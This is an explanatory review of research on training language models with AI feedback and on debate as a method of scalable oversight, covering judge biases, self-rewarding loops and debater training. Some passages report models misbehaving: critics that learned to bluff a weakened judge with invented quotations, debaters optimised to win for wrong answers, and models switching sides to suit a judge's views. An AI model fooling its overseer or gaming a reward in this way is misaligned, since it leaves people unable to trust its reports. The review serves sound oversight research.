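The researchers started with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. After it answered, they asked it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and to rewrite it. The model criticised and rewrote its answer four times for each of 182,831 prompts, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

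This new model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model was given both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They trained a reward model using these probabilities as labels for harmlessness, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human judgment only for harmlessness. They then used this reward model to train the final assistant with reinforcement learning.

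Crowd workers found the assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the comparison favours the new method because these workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The older human labels came from workers who had not been given that instruction and had often rewarded evasion.

Too much training made the assistant harsh or repetitive. It added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", presumably because they had scored well. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4. The limit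 therefore reduces the influence of every verdict, including the biased ones.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Lee and colleagues compared training on AI labels with training on human labels. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used its labels to train a reward model and then a much smaller generator. They trained another generator the same way on human labels.

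When comparing summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback model to an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. People had no preference between the two feedback models. Both wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned model, averaging 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, compared with 132. Correcting for length lowered the win rates to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each model's lead over 50% was associated with length.

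The order of the answers affected small judges most. The table shows how often each size of PaLM 2 chose the same position after the answers swapped places, and how often its averaged verdict agreed with a person's.

| Judge | Same position chosen in both orders | Position usually favoured in these cases | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second | 73.8% |
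| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 56% | Second | 62.7% |

Averaging the two orders turns many of these verdicts into neutral labels. If a judge gives 80% to whichever answer comes second, each answer averages 50%. The reward model then learns that the two are equally good, even though the label carries no information about which is better.

Position bias is less dangerous in training than length bias. A generator does not control the order in which the judge sees answers, so it cannot learn to exploit position bias. As long as that order is random, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. A generator can, however, learn to write longer answers, and swapping their order does not prevent this.

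Lee and colleagues also used the judge's scores directly as rewards, which avoids relying on a reward model fitted to the early generator's answers. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting generator were the same model. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time, so a model can improve by learning from its own scores.

### One model that writes, judges and learns

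In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of training in a loop, so the judge changed along with the generator. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings, so the loop still depended on human judgment at the start.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, unless their scores were equal. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with the direct preference method of Rafailov and colleagues. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

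| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Answer length, relative to the start | Agreement with human rankings as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | 9.9% | 100% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 142% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 234% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the loop added no new judging examples. It also wrote answers more than twice as long, and these win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. When they voted blind on answers to 50 prompts, they also favoured the later models, but people tend to prefer longer answers too. The model did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning in AlpacaEval, where extra text is less likely to help.

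In this experiment, the model scored its own answers, Claude 2 compared successive versions to decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 judged the final results. If all three favour long answers, their judgments will not reveal that bias.

### AI feedback in current training

According to Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, almost all modern post-training includes a preference-training stage that uses human feedback, AI feedback or direct preference optimisation. Earlier models either write the candidate answers or help to rank and select them.

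This description of the field does not establish how much of the feedback at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google comes from models. Developers can also combine several signals, as OpenAI did when it added user clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o. So the experiments on AI feedback show how a biased judge can affect a generator, but not how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's behaviour comes from such a judge.

### How a judge's bias enters the model

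*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models the reward from an AI judge as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the answer. By contrast, it treats human errors as random noise that averages out. This overstates the difference, since people also favour long and agreeable answers, but the formula works for any judge with a consistent bias.

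Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ if it has some irrelevant feature, such as being a tidy list. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best possible generator sets the reward equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the formula for answer B from the one for answer A removes that term. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives

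$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right).$$

If A and B are equally good and only A has the feature, their rewards differ by $b$, so training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{b/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which turns even odds into 7.4 to 1.

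A bonus of 0.2 is small by the standards of the earlier sections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with this bias picks the favoured answer in 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. The trained generator can be far more one-sided:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds of the favoured answer | Share of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
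| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Yuan and colleagues used a strength of 0.1. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward by 0.95 and the penalty by 0.05, equivalent to a strength of about 0.053. At that strength, the same bonus would produce odds of about 45 to 1.

The bonus can also make a worse answer win. In the example of the egg on the mountain, suppose the correct sentence is 0.15 better in quality than the wrong but tidy list. Without a bonus for lists, training at a strength of 0.1 would turn even odds into 4.5 to 1 for the correct sentence. With a bonus of 0.2, the list leads by 0.05, and the odds become 1.6 to 1 in favour of the list.

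These figures describe the optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. The starting odds also matter. If only 1% of the starting model's answers are tidy lists, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises their share to about 7%, not 88%. The same calculation applies to any feature a judge rewards, including agreement with the user (sycophancy) and traces of the judge's model family (preference leakage).

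### A bonus for predictable text

Some judges favour text that they find predictable, as Wataoka and colleagues found. If the judge and the starting generator are the same model, this preference makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the judge adds $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the quality of an answer, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. The best possible generator is then

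$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Without the preference, answers of equal quality keep their original probabilities. With $\lambda = \beta$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The table shows the probabilities of three equally good answers over repeated rounds. After each round, the updated model becomes both the judge and the new starting point.

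| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| B | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| C | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

After three rounds, the generator almost always gives answer A, although B and C are just as good. An unusual answer must be better than a common one just to avoid becoming rarer relative to it. With $\lambda = \beta = 0.1$, C would have to be about 0.09 points better than A for the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same in the first round.

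The example uses the probability of the whole answer. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a judge that responds to perplexity would also narrow the range of answers of a given length, but by an amount that depends on that length.

### What one round of training does

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (April 2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured how biases in reward models affect the generators trained on their verdicts. Reward models scored five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The researchers then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained Gemma 2 9B on the pairs for one round, with a penalty strength of 0.1.

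They then tried to remove the bias from two of the reward models. For each of five features, including length and bold text, they found the neurons whose activity was most strongly correlated with it. They held those neurons at their median values while the reward model scored answers. For comparison, they tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character.

The table shows how often the chosen answer in the training pairs was the longer one and how much Gemma's answers to MT-Bench questions changed after training.

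| Reward model | Longer answer chosen | Change in length | Change in bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 54.9% | +16% | +43% |
| GRM, neurons held constant | 51.7% | +14% | +36% |
| GRM, length penalty | 25.7% | −10% | +23% |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63.2% | +22% | +26% |
| FsfairX, neurons held constant | 63.4% | +22% | +24% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 41.1% | +2% | +3% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 50.8% | +26% | +33% |

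One round of training with any of the unmodified reward models made Gemma's answers longer and added bold text. Holding the neurons constant removed about an eighth of the increase in length for GRM and almost none for FsfairX. The researchers attribute the difference to how many neurons they changed, which was 1.7% in GRM but less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

The length penalty had a much larger effect. Shinoda and colleagues criticize it for lowering raw win rates on AlpacaEval by 3 to 7 points, but raw win rates favor longer answers. On the length-corrected measure, the penalty gained 3 to 7 points and the neuron method gained 0.4 to 4.4, and the penalty did better in all four combinations of reward model and generator.

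A reward model's preference for longer answers does not fully explain the results. INF-ORM chose the longer answer only about half the time, yet training on its verdicts increased length the most. That proportion does not measure how much longer the chosen answers were, and the difference may have been large. The training method may also contribute, since Shinoda and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation commonly makes answers longer. Removing a judge's bias might therefore not be enough to keep length constant.

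### What repeated rounds do

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-rewarding experiment with smaller models and reported win rates corrected for length. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Rounds completed | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Answer length, relative to the start |
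|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 124% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 158% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 185% |

The first round improved both the raw win rate and the win rate corrected for length. After that, the raw rate kept rising while the corrected rate fell almost to where it had started, so the later improvement on the leaderboard came from longer answers.

The model's verdicts were also inaccurate. On a benchmark for reward models, the judge derived from Mistral-7B-Instruct was right about 60% of the time, and the one derived from the base Mistral-7B about half the time. Training on such inaccurate verdicts gives a generator little information about quality, but can still push it consistently towards longer answers.

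Zhou and colleagues then used only pairs on which the written verdict agreed with the preference implied by the model's own training. They also averaged over both answer orders and, from the second round, penalised length. The corrected win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds. Answers became 35% longer in the first round but hardly changed in length after that, so repeated self-training need not keep making answers longer.

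The formula for the optimum implies that a constant bonus multiplies the odds again each round if every round continues from the previous model and compares the new model with it. With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.1, even odds become 7.4 to 1 after one round, 55 to 1 after two and 403 to 1 after three. If every round restarts from the original model and the bonus stays the same, the odds stay at 7.4 to 1.

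Roe and colleagues found a similar pattern. They seeded models with one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs over repeated cycles. GPT-4o mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers said a trait had grown if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

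With ordinary fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. A model that imitates its predecessor is trained to reproduce each behaviour at its existing rate, so nothing pushes the rate upwards. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth in the chat experiments was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated two of these runs ten times with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in five repeats and superstitious optimism in none.

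With preference training, by contrast, traits reliably grew across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued training from the latest model. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each cycle restarted training from the original model, traits mostly did not grow. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the growth stopped after the second cycle.

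Strong growth in a bias often made the text worse. Some fine-tuned models wrote almost nothing but emojis, which would be easy to notice. Preference-trained models stayed fairly coherent according to the judge, although their sentences became short and repetitive. A developer could therefore miss a growing bias more easily in preference training than in fine-tuning.

The newer answer always won in this experiment, so no judge chose between answers. The experiment shows that the effects of a constant preference can accumulate over rounds, but not that a particular judge's preference would stay constant. A real judge might stop rewarding a trait once it became extreme, or might reward a different one. The models were also small by current standards, and each trait had only 12 test questions.

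Self-rewarding training continues from the latest model, which is the condition under which traits grew. Roe and colleagues also cite Xu and others (2024), who found that models trained on their own outputs became more fluent but favoured their own writing more strongly. Restarting from the original model could limit this growth, but might also lose some of the improvement that repeated rounds are meant to achieve.

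### What the theoretical guarantees assume

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. Their proof covers a simplified version in which the model writes no verdicts. Instead, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it, so the reward favors predictable text and has no term for quality.

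The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the one that maximises the penalised reward.
- The model always gives its most likely answer at least some minimum probability $c$, for every prompt and in every round.
- The most likely answer always leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin $\gamma$ in log-probability.

After $T$ rounds with $n$ training pairs each, the guarantee limits the share of prompts on which the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

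$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right),$$

where $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model is unsure of its answers. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so the model eventually becomes confident even if it began uncertain.

The guarantee concerns the model's confidence and does not cover whether its answers are correct. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, training on this reward makes it more certain of the wrong answer. A bias that determines the most likely answer would also become stronger. The theorem therefore does not establish the protection that Fu and colleagues suggest it offers against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

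The minimum probability is also a demanding assumption for long answers. If a model gives each of the 200 tokens in its most likely answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Even with $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set to 1, the first part of the limit would fall below 100% only with more than 1.4 billion training pairs per round. The guarantee is more informative for short answers, such as a choice between a few options, because one answer can start with a substantial probability.

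## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate, unlike in ordinary AI feedback, a second model has a reason to point out the first one's mistakes to the judge. The best-known evidence for debate comes from experiments that hide a text from the judge, in which judges were right far more often after a debate than after a consultancy. However, much of the gain came from quotations that a program had checked, and debate helped little or not at all when the judge lacked ability rather than information.

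### The story experiment

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to have read. They kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and that most people given 45 seconds with the story got wrong. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong option that readers found most tempting.

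Both debaters could read the story. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate, which lasted three rounds. In each round the debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. They could mark passages as quotations, and a program checked whether those words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge saw each quotation labelled as verified or unverified. Consultants also had the story and the quotation checker.

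| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In these experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the arguments, and 21 people judged debates and consultancies about 47 questions. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

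Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the consultant to reveal a key passage. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage. Debates usually failed because the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, which happened in 67% of cases.

The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments around them. The model judge became less accurate when the debaters could not quote the text, but more accurate when they could only quote it, because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right.

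### Making debaters more persuasive

Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding debaters for winning, so it matters how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead of training their main debaters. In this method, the debater writes up to 32 versions of an argument and a second model picks the most persuasive one. The second model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, could not see the story either. It read each version next to a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", and picked the version it rated most likely to win. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to written criticism, but this helped less than best-of-N sampling.

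To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, switching sides. The researchers then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

$$P(\text{debater 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Developers can calculate a rating without knowing which answer is correct, so they could use it where no answer key exists.

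With an answer key, each debater can have two ratings, $E^C$ for when it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ for when it defends the wrong one. If a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

A judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to a 200-point advantage for the correct answer. If optimisation improved a model's defence of both answers equally, this advantage and the accuracy would stay the same. In the tournament, however, more persuasive debaters gained more from having the correct answer, and judges of their debates were more accurate. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged the same debates, although these judges were less accurate overall.

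Consultancy had the opposite trend, because optimisation helped consultants more when they were wrong. In a later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often cannot be very accurate when half the consultants are wrong. For example, if it accepts 95% of correct answers and 87% of wrong ones, it is right only 54% of the time.

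### Biases among the judges

Khan and colleagues ran a smaller tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, gave longer arguments clearly higher ratings. Without a length limit, the researchers could not tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or only lengthened them. They therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments with fewer than 70 or more than 150. If too few valid arguments remained, they shortened long ones to fit. Consultants had up to 300 words per round, so the judge received at most 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

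Position bias also appeared, most strongly in GPT-3.5. To correct for this, the researchers swapped the order of the debaters, which didn't require a new debate because the debaters never referred to themselves by name or letter. They expected GPT-4 Turbo to be unsure in debates where the swap reversed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in these debates, but it remained over 98% confident in 25% of them.

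Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that swapping the order of the answers did not significantly change average accuracy, even though judges often had a stronger position bias in debates than in other protocols. The researchers had already placed the correct answer first or second at random. They report that Khan and colleagues always put it first when using a single order, so without a swap, a judge that favoured the first debater would have looked more accurate than it was.

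Model judges also tended to believe what they read. With the first judging prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The researchers tested this by changing the labels in finished debates on 150 questions. After they wrote stricter instructions, the judge took the labels into account. Marking the wrong side's quotations as unverified then raised accuracy, and marking the correct side's as unverified lowered it.

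The model judges were overconfident in both debates and consultancies, while people were underconfident in debates. Human confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In ordinary debates, keeping only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. The same kind of filter works less well for an overconfident model judge, because it lets through many of the model's mistakes.

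Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model. Such a preference cannot affect the result when a model debates a copy of itself, but it could in the tournament, where different models debated each other. There, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 sampling came fourth when GPT-4 Turbo judged and seventh when Claude 2.1 judged. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because GPT-4 Turbo had also selected the arguments and may have chosen ones it would rate highly as a judge.

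### Judges that lack ability instead of the text

A judge that is not shown the story is weak in an unusual way, because it could answer easily if it were allowed to read. People who supervise more capable models may instead have all the information but be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations on nine tasks. In three, only the debaters saw an article. Five others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had no hidden text, and the ninth combined questions with images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strength judged.

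Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Simply reading the article was better still, even for Gemma. The results were less favourable on the five text tasks where nothing was hidden:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
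|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant to scalable oversight, since they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped these judges slightly or not at all. Khan and colleagues had earlier found the same problem when debates between GPT-4 models did not help Claude 2 answer general knowledge questions. A judge has to rely on the debaters if it has never seen the story, but it can ignore the debate and answer for itself if it knows something about the subject.

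The transcripts suggest that the judge's own mistakes in logic are another reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to such mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge could not recognise the refutation. Results from 2026 remain mixed for debates without a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports gains for people but no consistent gains for models, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when a weaker model judge benefits.

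Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a model would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues approximated this by selecting the transcripts in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article. On these questions, this version of consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate, since a judge who agrees with the model is usually right. When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often with debate. A developer who trains on the verdicts may care more about those cases, because rewarding a model's mistakes reinforces them.

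Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the link was weaker than in the story experiment, especially where no text was hidden. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. The researchers speculated that judges favour models from their own family, but they did not have a judge from another family rate the same debates. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, versions of GPT-3.5 took the bottom four places even when GPT-3.5 was the judge, so it may have been a poor debater.

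### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates instead of only selecting arguments. The debates were again about the QuALITY stories and had two rounds of speeches. The model, Llama 3 8B, was small and open, and it first learned the format from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence close to its actual accuracy.

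The debater then practised against itself. At each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and each speech earned a score $C$, the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Ordinary direct preference optimisation would record only which speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 0 to speech 1:

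$$P(0 \succ 1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \gamma = 7$$

If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or 80%. When two speeches have nearly equal scores, the target is near 50%, so the model learns little from a trivial difference. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the same version rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. An earlier attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan at Anthropic in 2023, did not show a significant gain.

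To find out why debate did better, the researchers added two stronger forms of consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
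| Debate | Both sides together, with replies to each other | 77% |

Most of the 9-point difference between single consultancy and debate came from letting the judge hear both sides and compare them directly. Only the last 2 points could come from rebuttal, and even these may be due to differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained. Judges were just as accurate after one round, when neither debater could reply, as after two. Khan et al. and Kenton, Siegel et al. also found no benefit from extra rounds. These experiments give little support to the original argument for debate, which was that a lie is easier to refute than to tell.

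Training changed how the models argued. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version. The trained consultant appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The debater's methods also worked on an ordinary GPT-4o judge, which it had not trained with. Across versions, the win rates given by that judge and by the fine-tuned judge used in training correlated at 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, apparently because the consultants had learned what impressed the training judge in particular.

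### Are the debaters just reluctant liars?

Debaters that had to defend a wrong answer sometimes gave up and conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. Khan and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which had encouraged the models to be honest. It raises a serious objection to their results, because a concession hands the judge the correct answer. If debaters concede on a share $c$ of the questions and the judge is right on a share $a$ of the others, then

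$$\text{accuracy} = c + (1-c)\,a.$$

An accuracy of 76% could mean that debaters conceded on 10% of questions and the judge decided 73% of the rest correctly. It could also mean that they conceded on half the questions and the judge was right on 52% of the rest, little better than guessing. A model trained to win would stop conceding, which would make debate nearly useless in the second case.

Khan and colleagues tried to keep concessions rare. They chose tempting wrong answers that a debater could support with real quotations, and they added a message from the debater confirming which answer it was defending. They also chose prompts by how often the debater won rather than how accurate the judge was, because a prompt that made every debater with a wrong answer give up would produce perfect accuracy but be worthless where nobody knows the answer. When they gave debaters defending wrong answers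 a separate prompt with advice on deception, accuracy rose, usually because those debaters admitted that their answer was wrong. On datasets such as MMLU, changing the prompt did not prevent concessions.

A reluctant debater may argue badly without conceding, so counting concessions would not settle the matter. A better test is to make debaters more persuasive and see whether the truth loses its advantage. In the tournament, the advantage grew. But the tournament used best-of-N sampling, which only chooses among arguments that an honesty-trained model already writes, so it cannot show what the model would write after being rewarded for successful lies.

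Arnesen and colleagues' training rewarded such lies, because the debater defended the wrong answer half the time and its reward depended on the judge's confidence in whichever answer it defended. If judges had been choosing the right answer only because the model was reluctant to lie, their accuracy should have fallen as training removed that reluctance. Instead, accuracy rose. But the test is limited because the model had already learned from transcripts in which people and GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong answers. This may have removed much of its reluctance before the first measurement, along with any accuracy that depended on it.

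Another result addresses the objection more directly. They asked the starting model which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the wrong one for 34% of the questions. On these questions, a debater assigned the wrong answer was presumably not arguing against its own view. The judge was still right 65.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% on the other questions, and its accuracy rose with the debaters' skill in both groups. Debaters' reluctance to argue against their own view may explain some of the difference between the groups, although the first group probably also contained harder questions.

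More extensive training does remove reluctance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The critic's reward increased as the judge's belief in the solution fell. Although the usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training, it rarely did so late in training. The judge's verdicts still stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic, where the model learned to fool the judge.

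This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, even a critic with a word limit learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. This bears out the objection that debaters trained to be honest are a poor guide to how debaters trained to win will behave. Whether the truth still wins with such debaters depends on the judge and the rules. A quotation checker like the one in the story experiment would expose the invented quotations, but not the false claims about what the problem meant.

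## What sways a debate besides the truth

A debater can win by being right, but also by speaking last, sounding like an expert or defending what the judge already believes. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 measured several of these influences. Rhetorical techniques swayed both people and models, while the evidence suggests that speaking order affects the two differently. Even so, people with opinions of their own held on to correct answers better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

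### Arguing for and against one's own view

In most debate experiments, the "dishonest" debater is the one that has to defend the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) objects that a debater is lying only if it also disbelieves the answer it defends. A model that believes the wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, without the disadvantage that a liar is supposed to have.

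They therefore used questions without an answer key and measured the models' views beforehand. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question five times, and a model's most common answer counted as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. Some of these were hardly dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have.

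Before some of the debates, one model chose which side to defend. Its prompt included an instruction to convince the judge and described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Having an opponent had no consistent effect. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, and the other two switched more often in consultancies, where a model argues alone.

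This switching resembles sycophancy in ordinary answers, except that the prompt had told the models to win, so switching was a reasonable way to follow instructions. It still matters for debates in which models choose their own answers, as in the original proposal. If both debaters know the judge's opinions, both may choose the answer the judge wants to hear.

Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates and was instructed to be objective; the described judge was fictional. Each pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. Each debate had three rounds, with speeches of about 200 words. Each model had one Elo rating for defending its own view and another for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own view, and they also won more consultancies when they did so.

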